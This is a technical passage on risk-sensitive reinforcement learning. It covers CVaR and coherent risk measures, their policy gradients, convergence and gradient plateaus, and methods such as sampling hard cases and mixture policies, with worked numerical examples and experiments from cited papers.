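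Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve this by measuring progress instead of the remaining shortfall. In the present notation, they define

U(s, b) = max(0, b) − W(s, b)

This is the amount by which the best policy is expected to reduce the current shortfall. Substituting it into the equation for W gives

U(s, b) = max over a of E[ max(0, b) − max(0, b − R₁) + γ · U(S₁, (b − R₁)/γ) ]

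The first two terms act as a reward at every step. A reward of 3 counts as 3 if the target is 10, but as only 2 if the target is 2, because the agent has then reached the target. Once the target is 0 or below, gains count for nothing, but a loss that takes the agent below the target still counts.

If every reward lies between −R and R, then U lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Each application of the equation shrinks the distance between any two bounded guesses by a factor of γ, so value iteration converges to the right answer from any bounded guess, including 0. Targets outside the range of U can be treated as the nearest end of that range, so a grid over a bounded interval is enough.

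If no reward is positive, rounding each new target up to the grid gives a lower bound on the optimal CVaR, and rounding it down gives an upper bound. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward always meets this condition, and it leaves the best policy unchanged when the process never ends. For a grid spacing of Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the optimum. This guarantee can be loose when α is small. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and Δ = 0.04, it only places each bound within 7.2 of the optimum. The lower bound is still useful, because the policy that comes with it always achieves at least that value.

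Muni and colleagues also give a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. The reward determines how every target changes, so the algorithm can update its value estimates for all the targets on the grid after each observed transition, and the agent does not have to practise with each target separately.

They tested both algorithms on a simulated robot that has to cross a map with craters. The reward is −1 for every step and −10 for entering a crater, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used about 5,000 target values and 10 random seeds, and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times for levels of α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot increasingly took a longer, safer route and entered fewer craters. At small α, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean.

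Q-learning agreed closely with value iteration after about 50,000 training iterations, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes and the Q-learning results varied more. The upper and lower bounds converged as the grid became finer. These are small problems with tables of values, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### Keeping the whole distribution

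Distributional dynamic programming stores the full distribution of the return instead of a single value. Marthe and colleagues showed that storing the distribution does not by itself let dynamic programming optimise more objectives. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik showing that common distributional algorithms, which choose actions by the CVaR of the stored distributions, optimise neither the static nor the nested objective.

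Pires and colleagues combine stored distributions with Bäuerle and Ott's extra number, which they call stock and which equals the remaining target with its sign reversed. They then ask which objectives the method can optimise, and find two conditions that are both necessary and sufficient when the number of steps is fixed:

- If one set of returns is at least as good as another from every augmented state, it must still be at least as good when the starting augmented state is random.
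- Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order.

Every expected utility of the stock plus the return satisfies the first condition. The mean shortfall satisfies both conditions, so one can optimise CVaR by finding the best distributions for all starting stocks and then searching a grid for the best starting stock. Almost any starting distributions with bounded means will work.

For processes that never end, Pires and colleagues prove that the method works if the objective also changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution, as the mean shortfall does. The method can fail for an objective without this property. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait a step and receive nothing for it, and wants to maximise the probability that its return exceeds 0. Discounting makes the reward smaller but never 0, so waiting one more step always looks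 as good as taking the reward now. An agent that follows the resulting table may wait forever and receive nothing.

In the video game Pong, a single trained neural-network agent built on these principles could reach various specific scores within a range, depending on its starting stock. This shows that a network can learn to use the stock, although the task was to reach a requested score, not to maximise CVaR.

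*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the method to other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). People often discount roughly this way, preferring 1 dollar now to 1.10 dollars tomorrow, but 1.10 dollars in 366 days to 1 dollar in 365. If the number of steps is fixed and the policy can also depend on the time, the method no longer needs the condition about multiplying by γ. It then covers the optimized certainty equivalents, including the entropic measure and mixtures of the mean and CVaR.

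In one example, an agent chooses between six targets on a grid with different delays and risks. The best target is different for each of the six combinations of risk attitude (the mean, or the entropic measure with β = 0.5 or 1.5) and discounting (exponential or hyperbolic). The agent that maximises the mean chooses an earlier target under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting, while both cautious agents choose a later one.

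## How is the policy gradient of a coherent measure computed?

Exact methods need a table or grid over augmented states, which is too large for many problems. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy. For the mean, the gradient is the earlier formula E[G · X]. Here G = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the score of a trajectory ω, which is one complete run of the policy. The score also equals ∇ log p(ω), where p(ω) is the probability of ω.

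A coherent measure is harder to differentiate because θ changes the trajectory probabilities, the worst-case distribution and possibly the risk envelope. Tamar, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor solved this problem for all coherent measures in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*.

### Differentiating a minimum

Write each distribution in the envelope as q(ω) = p(ω)ξ(ω), where the weight ξ(ω) is the factor by which q changes the probability of ω. The measure is then

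φ(X) = min over ξ of Σ p(ω) ξ(ω) X(ω)

subject to ξ ≥ 0, Σ p(ω)ξ(ω) = 1 and further constraints fᵢ(ξ, p) ≤ 0 that describe the particular measure. The return X(ω) does not depend on θ, since the trajectory already fixes every reward.

The Lagrangian adds the constraints to the objective, each with its own multiplier:

L = Σ p(ω)ξ(ω)X(ω) − λ(Σ p(ω)ξ(ω) − 1) + Σᵢ μᵢ fᵢ(ξ, p), with μᵢ ≥ 0

The solution is a saddle point, where the weights ξ* minimise L, the multipliers λ* and μᵢ* maximise it, and L equals φ(X).

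A small change in θ shifts the saddle point, but the envelope theorem lets us ignore the shift when computing the gradient, because a small move in ξ near its minimum, or in the multipliers near their maximum, changes L only to second order. For example, the minimum of x² − 2θx over x is −θ², which has slope −2θ. Differentiating x² − 2θx with respect to θ while holding x fixed gives −2x, which is also −2θ at the minimizer x = θ.

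We can therefore fix ξ*, λ* and μᵢ* and differentiate only p. The likelihood-ratio identity ∇p = p · G turns the result into an average over trajectories:

∇φ(X) = E[ ξ* · G · (X − λ*) ] + Σᵢ μᵢ* ∇fᵢ(ξ*, p)

Subtracting a constant from X in the gradient formula makes no difference for the mean, because E[G] = 0, but it matters for a coherent measure because E[ξ*G] is generally not 0. A change in the policy may make the heavily weighted trajectories more likely, and the weights must then fall so that q still sums to 1. The multiplier λ* accounts for this adjustment.

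The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, a bounded score, and an envelope defined by known convex constraints that are smooth in p. At least one set of weights must satisfy the inequality constraints strictly. CVaR, the mean minus the semideviation, and the spectral measures meet these conditions.

### The gradient of CVaR

For CVaR the only extra constraint is ξ ≤ 1/α. It does not involve p, so the last sum in the formula is 0. The worst-case weights are 1/α for returns below the VaR and 0 for returns above it, and λ* is the VaR itself:

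∇CVaR(X) = (1/α) · E[ G · min(0, X − VaR) ]

For a continuous distribution, the gradient of CVaR is the average of G · (X − VaR) over the worst α fraction of trajectories. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor had already proved this case by a longer calculation. Trajectories whose return equals the VaR contribute nothing, so if they have positive probability, it doesn't matter how much of it we count in the worst α fraction.

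*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* writes the formula as a conditional mean and extends it to discrete distributions, but the formula has to divide by α there. If the lottery's loss has probability p, its CVaR at α = 0.75 is 100 − 200p near p = 0.4, so the slope is −200. The formula above gives this slope, while the mean conditional on a loss gives −375 because it divides by the loss probability, 0.4, instead of 0.75.

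The theorem also allows any saddle point to be used, but this makes sense only where φ has a gradient. At α = 0.4, the lottery's CVaR is 100 − 375p for p up to 0.4 and −50 for larger p. At the kink, p = 0.4, every number from −50 to 100 is a valid λ*, so the theorem can give any slope from 0 to −375.

### Ten trajectories by hand

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, and each time it either plays the lottery or takes a sure 10. It plays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which is one half at θ = 0. The score is then 0.5 for playing and −0.5 for taking the 10, so a run's total score is 1 if the agent played twice, 0 if it played once and −1 if it never played. The table shows a possible batch of ten runs, with weights for CVaR at α = 0.25.

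| Runs | Times played | Return X | Score G | Weight ξ* | ξ* · G · (X − VaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −100 | 1 | 4 | −240 |
| 2 | 1 | −40 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The worst quarter of ten runs is two and a half runs. The run that lost 100 gets the full weight of 1/α = 4. The two runs that lost 40 share the remaining one and a half, so each gets a weight of 3. The VaR is −40 and the estimated CVaR is −64. The gradient estimate is the average of the last column over all ten runs, −240/10 = −24.

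The ordinary gradient for the mean, estimated as the average of G · X, is 11. Playing more often would therefore raise the mean and lower the CVaR. The exact gradients at θ = 0 are 15 for the mean and −19.2 for the CVaR, so both estimates have the right sign, although the CVaR estimate uses only one run. A step of 0.01 times the CVaR estimate moves θ to −0.24 and the probability of playing to 0.44, which raises the true CVaR from −47.2 to −42.2.

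### Semideviation and the constraint terms

For the mean minus c times the lower semideviation, let D = max(0, E[X] − X) be the shortfall below the mean. The gradient is

∇φ(X) = ∇E[X] − c · ( E[G · D] + P(X < E[X]) · ∇E[X] )

provided that no return exactly equals the mean. The last term is there because raising the mean also widens the shortfall of every return below it.

The variant that squares the shortfalls uses S = √E[D²], and its gradient is

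∇φ(X) = ∇E[X] − (c/S) · ( ½E[G · D²] + E[D] · ∇E[X] )

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* omits the factor ½ from its formula. Its proof treats the constraint on the weights as independent of θ, but that constraint limits a mean square under p, which changes with the policy. For a return that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, S = √p · (1 − p), whose slope at p = 0.25 is 0.25. The formula gives this value with the ½ and gives 1 without it.

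Entropic value-at-risk also has a constraint that depends on p, because it limits the relative entropy E[ξ log ξ]. The constraint term then cancels part of the first term and leaves

∇EVaR(X) = −(1/β*) · E[ ξ* · G ], with ξ* = exp(−β*X) / E[exp(−β*X)]

where β* is the best β in the definition of the measure.

### When the weights have no formula

For a general coherent measure, a program can find the weights numerically. It runs the policy N times, records each return and score, and replaces p with a probability of 1/N for each run. It then solves the minimisation over ξ with a standard convex solver, which returns the weights and multipliers, and puts them into the gradient formula. The problem has one unknown weight per run, so each policy update with a batch of 10,000 runs involves solving for 10,000 weights.

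The method is consistent, meaning that the estimated value and gradient converge to the true ones with probability 1 as N grows. This holds if the saddle points stay within a bounded set and the sampled envelopes approach the true one. The result doesn't give a convergence rate or an error bound for a given N. With a finite batch, the estimate is generally biased because the same runs determine both the weights and the average.

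Bounds of that kind exist for particular measures. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, study the expectile, a coherent measure that balances gains against shortfalls. For a level ν of at most one half, the expectile of a return is the number e that satisfies

ν · E[max(0, X − e)] = (1 − ν) · E[max(0, e − X)]

At ν = 0.25 the lottery's expectile is 0, because 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 and 0.75 × 0.4 × 50 are both 15. Differentiating the equation that defines e gives the gradient directly:

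∇e = E[ G · v · (X − e) ] / E[v], where v is ν if X > e and 1 − ν otherwise

The program only has to find the number e, which it can do by bisection. Patel and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this gradient estimate is at most a constant divided by the number of runs.

They also trained policies for three simulated robots. On a one-legged hopping robot, the most cautious expectile policy had a mean return of 1,055, against 340 for a policy trained to maximise the mean. Its standard deviation was also larger, at 656 against 130. A policy that fully maximised the mean could not have a lower mean return than the cautious one, so the comparison reflects how hard the task was to learn more than any benefit of caution. Patel and colleagues note that the mean-based method never found a reasonable policy for this robot.

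### The gradient of the nested objective

The nested objective needs a gradient at every step. If the reward r(s) depends only on the current state, the risk-averse Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

V(s) = r(s) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s) ξ(s′) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s) averages the transition probabilities over the policy's actions. The parameters affect V(s) through the choice of action in s and through the values V(s′) of later states. The envelope theorem again lets us fix the worst-case weights ξ*ₛ and the multiplier λ*ₛ of each state, so that

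∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) h(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) ξ*ₛ(s′) ∇V(s′)

where, for CVaR,

h(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ*ₛ(s′) (V(s′) − λ*ₛ)

Other measures may add constraint terms to h, as in the static case. Substituting the equation for ∇V into itself repeatedly gives

∇V(s₀) = E*[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) h(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the expectation E*, the next state follows the reweighted probabilities P(s′ | s)ξ*ₛ(s′), while the action in each term comes from the policy. For example, if a robot slips with probability 0.1 and slipping leads to the worst next state, then under CVaR at α = 0.5 it slips with probability 0.2 in these trajectories. The formula follows *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which also applies the discount factor to λ*ₛ, unlike the 2015 version.

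The algorithm that uses this formula alternates between a critic, which estimates V for the current policy, and an actor, which updates θ. Because V is also the value function of a robust MDP, *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* adapts a method for robust MDPs to estimate it. The critic approximates V as a linear function of state features and fits it by repeated regression, finding the worst-case weights for each visited state in the process.

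The convergence guarantee for this fitting requires every weight ξ to stay below 1/γ. CVaR weights can reach 1/α, so α must be larger than γ. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee covers α = 0.95 but not α = 0.5.

The actor then draws trajectories from the reweighted transitions. For each state and action along them, it draws several more next states from the ordinary transitions to estimate h. As the number of samples grows, the error in the gradient shrinks to a multiple of the critic's largest error.

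Sampling from the reweighted transitions requires a simulator whose probabilities the program can change. Huang and colleagues point out that such sampling is rarely possible. For example, a robot practising on a real floor cannot make itself slip twice as often. Multiplying the weights ξ along each path would correct ordinary trajectories, but at α = 0.25 the product over ten steps can exceed a million. Huang and colleagues instead use ordinary samples to estimate, for each state, the ratio of how often the reweighted process visits it to how often the ordinary one does. They find these ratios using the condition that visits to each state must balance visits to the states that lead there.

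Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, avoid the reweighted process entirely. Let Q(s, a) be the nested value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They move θ along the gradient of

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

while holding Q fixed, where d can be any distribution that gives every state a positive probability. This is generally not the gradient of V(s₀). It works because of monotonicity, as the Bellman equation does: shifting the policy towards actions with higher Q in every state cannot lower the value of any state. Luo and Delage prove that the updates converge to an optimal policy when a table stores a separate parameter for each state and action, Q is exact and the learning rate is small.

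Luo and Delage's objective also treats the policy's randomness differently. In the 2015 version, a random choice of action is part of the risk, so an agent that tosses a coin between a sure 0 and a sure 10 has a value of 0 under CVaR at α = 0.5. Luo and Delage apply φ to each action separately and average the results, which gives 5. They argue that an agent that counts its own exploration as risk may explore too little.

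Their critic for CVaR learns from single transitions by storing two numbers for each state and action. One is an estimate q of the VaR. It goes up by a small amount if the observed total y = r + γV(s′) is at least q, and down by a different amount otherwise. The other is an estimate of the CVaR, which moves more slowly towards q − max(0, q − y)/α.

### A choice between three assets

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* illustrates the static method with a trading agent that invests in one of three assets. The first has a normally distributed return with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The second is also normal, with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. (The paper writes N(4, 6), and its results make sense only if 6 is the standard deviation.) The third has a Pareto-distributed return with minimum 1 and mean 3, and its occasional very large returns make the variance infinite.

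The agent picks each asset with probability proportional to exp(θᵢ). Three training runs used different objectives, with 10,000 samples per gradient estimate. The table shows the assets' exact scores and the asset each trained policy should choose.

| Objective | Normal, mean 1 | Normal, mean 4 | Pareto | Best asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 3 | Normal, mean 4 |
| Mean minus semideviation | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.64 | Pareto |
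| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 | −2 | −∞ | Normal, mean 1 |

The semideviation here is the squared variant, S. The table shows the choices the two risk-averse policies learned. The policy trained on the standard deviation chose poorly. For every threshold, the Pareto asset is no more likely than the first asset to return less than that threshold. The Pareto asset always returns more than 1, while half the time the first asset returns less than 1, and about 16 per cent of the time it loses money.

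A measure that is monotone and law-invariant can never score the first asset higher. Mean minus standard deviation can, because it penalises the Pareto asset's rare, enormous gains. If the agent threw away everything the Pareto asset paid above 3, it would score about 1.12 on this objective, the best of any option. The objective itself causes the wrong choice, so a better gradient estimate or more training would only lead the agent to the wrong asset more reliably.

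### What coherence provides, and measures without it

Before 2015, researchers had derived separate gradient formulas for exponential utility, the variance and CVaR. A single formula covers every coherent measure, because each one is a minimum of means and the envelope theorem applies to all of them. To optimise a new coherent measure, a designer only has to write down the constraints of its envelope. The approach also extends to some measures that are not coherent. A convex measure is a minimum of means with a penalty added to each, and Coache and Jaimungal later used the same kind of argument for nested convex measures.

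*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies the envelope and Lagrangian to uncertainty about which MDP is the true one, with probabilities from a Bayesian posterior. The policy does not affect those probabilities, so the formula weights the gradient of the loss under each possible model by ξ*.

*A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2022) covers measures that need not be coherent or convex, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as long as their gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in θ. The algorithm needs only estimates of the measure itself. It picks a random unit vector u, runs the policies with parameters θ + δu and θ − δu, and divides the difference in their estimated values by 2δ to get the slope in that direction. Multiplying each slope by its u,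 averaging over many directions, and scaling by the number of parameters estimates the gradient.

After K updates, the expected squared length of the gradient is provably at most proportional to 1/√K. The bound also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it weak for neural networks. One version of the method runs the perturbed policies and uses 2K trajectories per update, so 10,000 updates take 20,000 trajectories each, or 200 million in total. Another version reuses trajectories from one fixed policy.

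An agent that observes complete trajectories can estimate the gradient of the variance with the likelihood-ratio formula ∇Var(X) = E[G · X²] − 2E[X]E[G · X]. Vijayan and Prashanth avoid the likelihood-ratio approach because its usual form, written with value functions, requires the gradient of the value at every state.

Their other main example is distortion risk measures, which replace the probability P(X > x) with g(P(X > x)) for an increasing function g. Every g they list gives extra weight to good returns, so the resulting measures are not superadditive and encourage risk. For example, with g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)², the value of a return is the mean of the better of two draws, which makes the lottery worth 76, above its mean of 40. With g(s) = s², the value is the mean of the worse of two draws, which is the spectral measure from an earlier section. Their theory doesn't cover CVaR because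 its g has a kink.

For distortion measures, Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, use a direct formula. Write F(x) for the probability that X is at most x. Its gradient is the average of G over the trajectories with returns of at most x, with all other trajectories counting as 0. The gradient of the measure is then

∇φ(X) = −∫ g′(1 − F(x)) ∇F(x) dx

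A program can compute this gradient by sorting the returns in a batch, without a convex solver. Pachal and colleagues also derive the second derivatives, which let the algorithm move away from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not locally optimal. Their theory includes functions g that are not increasing, such as the one for the Gini deviation, a measure of spread. In tests on a cliff walk, a balancing pole and a simulated humanoid, their method found risk-seeking policies with a higher mean return than the policies found by its risk-neutral counterpart.

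## Does following that gradient lead to a good policy?

An exact gradient guarantees only that a small enough step improves the policy. Repeated steps can still end far from the best policy, and with coherent measures this happens even in tiny problems that are easy to solve when optimizing the mean. Huang and colleagues give the example of a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. The first arm returns −1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the second always returns −0.5. The policy's only parameter is θ, the probability of choosing the first arm.

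The mean return is −0.5 − 0.3θ, which falls as θ rises, so gradient steps lead to the best policy, θ = 0, from any starting point. CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.5 − 4θ for θ up to 0.125 and exactly −1 for every larger θ. Above 0.125, the first arm's losses have a probability of more than 0.1, so they fill the whole worst tenth of outcomes. Choosing the first arm slightly less often leaves that tenth unchanged, so the gradient is 0. Gradient ascent that starts at θ = 0.5 therefore stays there, although always choosing the second arm would raise CVaR from −1 to −0.5.

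| Risk level α | Value before the plateau | Plateau begins at θ | Starting points with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | −0.5 − 0.3θ | no plateau | none |
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.8θ | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 − 1.6θ | 0.3125 | 69% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 − 4θ | 0.125 | 87.5% |

A smaller α makes the plateau wider but not lower, since its value is −1 in every row. The plateau disappears once α exceeds 0.8, the probability that the first arm loses, contrary to Huang and colleagues' claim that only the mean has a unique stationary point in this bandit.

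### When a zero gradient means the best policy

A nonzero gradient can also lead to the worse of two policies. For example, policies A and B from the earlier section on coin tosses have CVaRs of 6 and 5 at α = 0.5. If the agent follows A with probability t and B otherwise, the CVaR is 5 − 2t for t up to one half and 2 + 4t for larger t. Gradient ascent that starts with t below one half therefore moves towards B and stops there. This can happen because CVaR is convex in the distribution, so a mixture of two policies can have a lower CVaR than either policy alone.

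The mean avoids both problems because it is gradient dominated. A function f is gradient dominated if there is a constant C such that, for every θ,

f* − f(θ) ≤ C · max over θ′ of ∇f(θ) · (θ′ − θ)

where f* is the highest value of f. The right-hand side is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any permitted change of θ. If the gradient predicts no improvement, the left-hand side must be 0, so θ is already optimal. The function may still have a complicated shape. Agarwal and colleagues, and separately Bhandari and Russo, had shown in 2019 that the expected return of an MDP has this property under suitable conditions.

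A single decision under CVaR shows what goes wrong. Let p be the outcome probabilities under the current policy, ξ its worst-case weights, λ its VaR and V its CVaR, and let p\*, λ\* and V\* be the corresponding quantities for the best policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with λ\* as the target, together with the limit ξ ≤ 1/α, gives

V\* ≤ λ\* + Σ p\*ξ(X − λ\*)

Since Σ pξ = 1, V equals λ\* + Σ pξ(X − λ\*). Subtracting and rearranging gives

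V\* − V ≤ Σ (p\* − p)ξ(X − λ) + (λ − λ\*)(Σ p\*ξ − 1)

The first term is the improvement that the gradient predicts for a move to the best policy. The second is a remainder, which arises because the weights and the VaR would change along the way. In the bandit at θ = 0.5, the gradient predicts no improvement, so the remainder of 0.5 is the whole gap. For policies A and B at t = 0.25, the gradient predicts that switching to A would lower the value by 1.5, but the remainder is 3, so switching would actually raise the value by 1.5.

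The dependence on α also comes from the remainder. The weights ξ average to 1 under the current policy, but under another policy their average can be anything from 0 to 1/α. If the best policy often produces an outcome that is rare and heavily weighted under the current policy, the remainder can be of order 1/α. The bound can therefore grow as α shrinks, but the actual gap can't exceed the range of the returns, and in the bandit it stays at 0.5 however small α is.

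Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the nested objective when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action:

V\*(s₀) − V(s₀) ≤ D · (M + ε_L + ε_U)

Here M is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts, and ε_L is the remainder above, averaged over states. ε_U accounts for envelope constraints that change with the policy, as they do for the mean minus the semideviation, and is 0 for CVaR. D is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does, both under the current worst-case weights. It is large when the current policy rarely reaches states that the best policy visits often. The mean has a similar factor, but both remainders are 0 because all its weights equal 1.

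The bound can hold with equality. In the paper's example, one action always costs 1 and the other costs 1 only a tenth of the time. At α = 0.5, a policy that takes the first action with probability 4/9 has a value of −1, while the best policy has a value of −0.2. A probability of 4/9 puts the policy at the edge of the plateau, where a step towards the better action would help. Any higher probability puts it on the plateau.

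With a suitable step size, the best policy found in T gradient steps falls short of the optimum by at most ε_L + ε_U plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T. This assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with θ, which can fail for CVaR because it has kinks.

The plateau in the bandit depends on counting the policy's random choice of arm as risk. The actor-critic method from the previous section that applies CVaR to each action separately would give the arms values of −1 and −0.5 and average them. At α = 0.1, the objective would then be −0.5 − 0.5θ, which is again a straight line. This is consistent with that method's proof of convergence to an optimal policy. The static objective can't be changed in the same way because it applies the risk measure to the distribution of complete runs, which includes the policy's random choices.

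### Reweighting states instead of paths

Even a gradient that points in the right direction can be hard to estimate. For the nested objective, multiplying the weights ξ along ordinary paths gives the correct answer on average, but the products can become very large, as in the previous section's ten-step example. Suppose each step leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, independently of earlier steps. At α = 0.5, the worst-case process always moves to the bad state, so the weight is 2 for a bad state and 0 for a good one. After ten steps, only one path in 1,024 has a nonzero product, and its product is 1,024. About nine in ten batches of 100 runs would give an estimate of 0 for that step, and the rest would give one that is far too large. In the worst case, the variance grows by a factor of 1/α with every step.

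Huang and colleagues avoid these products with their ratio w(s) of reweighted to ordinary visits to each state. In the example, w is 2 for the bad state and 0 for the good one, however long the run. If d(s) is the discounted share of time that the ordinary process spends in s, the balance condition for these ratios is

w(s′)d(s′) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s′ = s₀, otherwise 0] + γ Σₛ d(s) w(s) P(s′ | s) ξₛ(s′)

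The sum is an average over ordinary transitions, so a program can estimate it from data and search for the w that makes both sides equal. If the ratios and the critic are accurate, the gradient provably shrinks towards 0 during training. The policy therefore approaches a stationary point, which may be a plateau.

They tested the method on Cliffwalk, a grid of 4 by 12 cells. Every move has a cost of 1, and the shortest route to the goal runs beside a cliff, where entering has a cost of 100. In a second version, the cells next to the cliff are slippery, so the agent can slide into it. At α = 1 the agent learned the shortest route in both versions, but on slippery ground it often failed to reach the goal. At α = 0.25 it learned a longer route away from the cliff. The method that multiplies weights along paths diverged in both versions and could learn only on a grid of 2 by 4 cells.

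At α = 0.25 the agent also took the long route when the ground was not slippery. This is a mistake, because following a fixed route there carries no risk, so the shortest route is best at every α. As in the bandit, the likely cause is that the agent still chooses some moves at random early in training, and a random move beside the cliff can bring a penalty of 100.

### Blindness to success

For the static objective, only the worst α fraction of runs contributes to the CVaR gradient. With 400 runs per update and α = 0.01, four runs determine the update. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) proves that sampling directly from the worst α fraction would reduce the variance of the estimate to at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, 400 such runs would estimate the gradient at least as precisely as 8,000 ordinary ones.

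More runs would not fix the other problem, called blindness to success. A run that succeeds because the agent tried a better strategy has a high return, so it falls outside the worst α fraction and the update leaves it out. The runs left out are often the ones the agent should imitate.

In some problems this stops learning. Greenberg and colleagues define a β-tail barrier as a return distribution whose worst β fraction consists of one repeated value. The bandit has such a barrier with β = 0.8θ. If β is greater than α, the VaR equals the repeated value, so runs at that value contribute nothing to the gradient. Better runs also contribute nothing because their weight is 0. Barriers are common when rewards take few values, for example when every run that times out scores the same.

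A finite batch can break the deadlock by luck, if it contains so few of the bad runs that the estimated VaR rises above the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at any point in n updates of N runs each is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

A batch of N runs should contain about βN at the barrier, and the VaR escapes only if fewer than about αN appear. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a sample proportion is far from its expected value, shows that the chance of this falls exponentially as N grows. The policy doesn't change until the VaR escapes, so the same bound applies to each update. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million.

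The theorem applies only when returns are exactly equal, so a little noise in the rewards would remove the barrier, though it would not help much. If the bandit's loss were −1 plus a small random amount, the gradient on the former plateau would be proportional to the size of that noise.

The main test is the Guarded Maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present with probability 0.2 and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with mean 32. The average penalty per crossing is therefore 6.4, and the shortest path has the highest mean return. In the worst 5 per cent of crossings, however, the average penalty is about 76, so the longer path around the zone is best at α = 0.05.

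The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned the long path. It took that path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of these runs appeared in the worst 5 per cent. In most updates, all of the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. At one stage, 90 per cent of runs ended this way.

### Starting neutral and sampling hard cases

Greenberg and colleagues change both the risk level and the data. The risk level used for updates starts at 1 and falls linearly to α over the first 80 per cent of training. Early updates therefore use runs of every quality, and no barrier can be wider than the starting level of 1.

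A sampler also changes the simulation's conditions. In the maze, it shifts how often the guard appears and how much the guard charges towards the values that have produced the worst returns. A fifth of the runs keep the original conditions, in case different conditions become the difficult ones as the policy improves. Each run from altered conditions gets a weight that corrects for the change in how often those conditions occur.

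In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were used. With only the sampler, it remained blind to successful runs. With only the falling risk level, it saw successful runs but settled on the short path while it was still nearly neutral. The explanation given is that the sampler keeps the agent cautious while the risk level is still high. But with exact correcting weights, over-sampling would reduce the gradient's noise without changing its average. The program limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which can give high-penalty guards more influence than their true frequency justifies, and this may partly explain the caution.

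Two other tests had more realistic settings:

- In a driving game at α = 0.01, the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4 per cent of runs. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent and avoided all the rare accidents that the mean-trained agent had. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR than training on the mean.
- In a task of assigning servers to user requests, the standard CVaR gradient learned to run eight servers at all times. The combined method normally ran five and added more at peaks.

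To use the sampler, a designer must be able to control the environment and know which parameters to vary. This is possible with a simulator, or when the designer can choose when and where to collect driving data, but not in many other problems.

### Borrowing from a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters in only a few states. A driver on an empty motorway can behave like a neutral one. Their policy is a mixture in each state s:

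π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a | s)

The risk-neutral component πⁿ learns from stored data on all past runs. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable component π′ and the weight w(s), which lies between 0 and 1. Because πⁿ soon reaches the goal in many runs, the worst returns are no longer all the same.

They tested it on a smaller, 6-by-6 maze, where one cell on the short path gives a reward with mean −1 and standard deviation 30. The standard gradient was 0 most of the time. The mixture learned the longer path, with a high w(s) only near the start, where the two routes separate. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down safely, they added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 to the reward for landing on the right half of the ground. The mixture matched the mean-trained agent's return and landed on the left more often.

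In Lunar Lander, when they trained the neutral component first and then froze it, the resulting cautious policy was poor. They suggest that the neutral network had trained mostly on states along its own usual route and performed badly elsewhere.

On the driving game at α = 0.05, the mixture and the 2022 method both beat the standard gradient, and the 2022 method was slightly better. Unlike the mixture, it could control the other car. Combining the two gave about the same result as the 2022 method alone.

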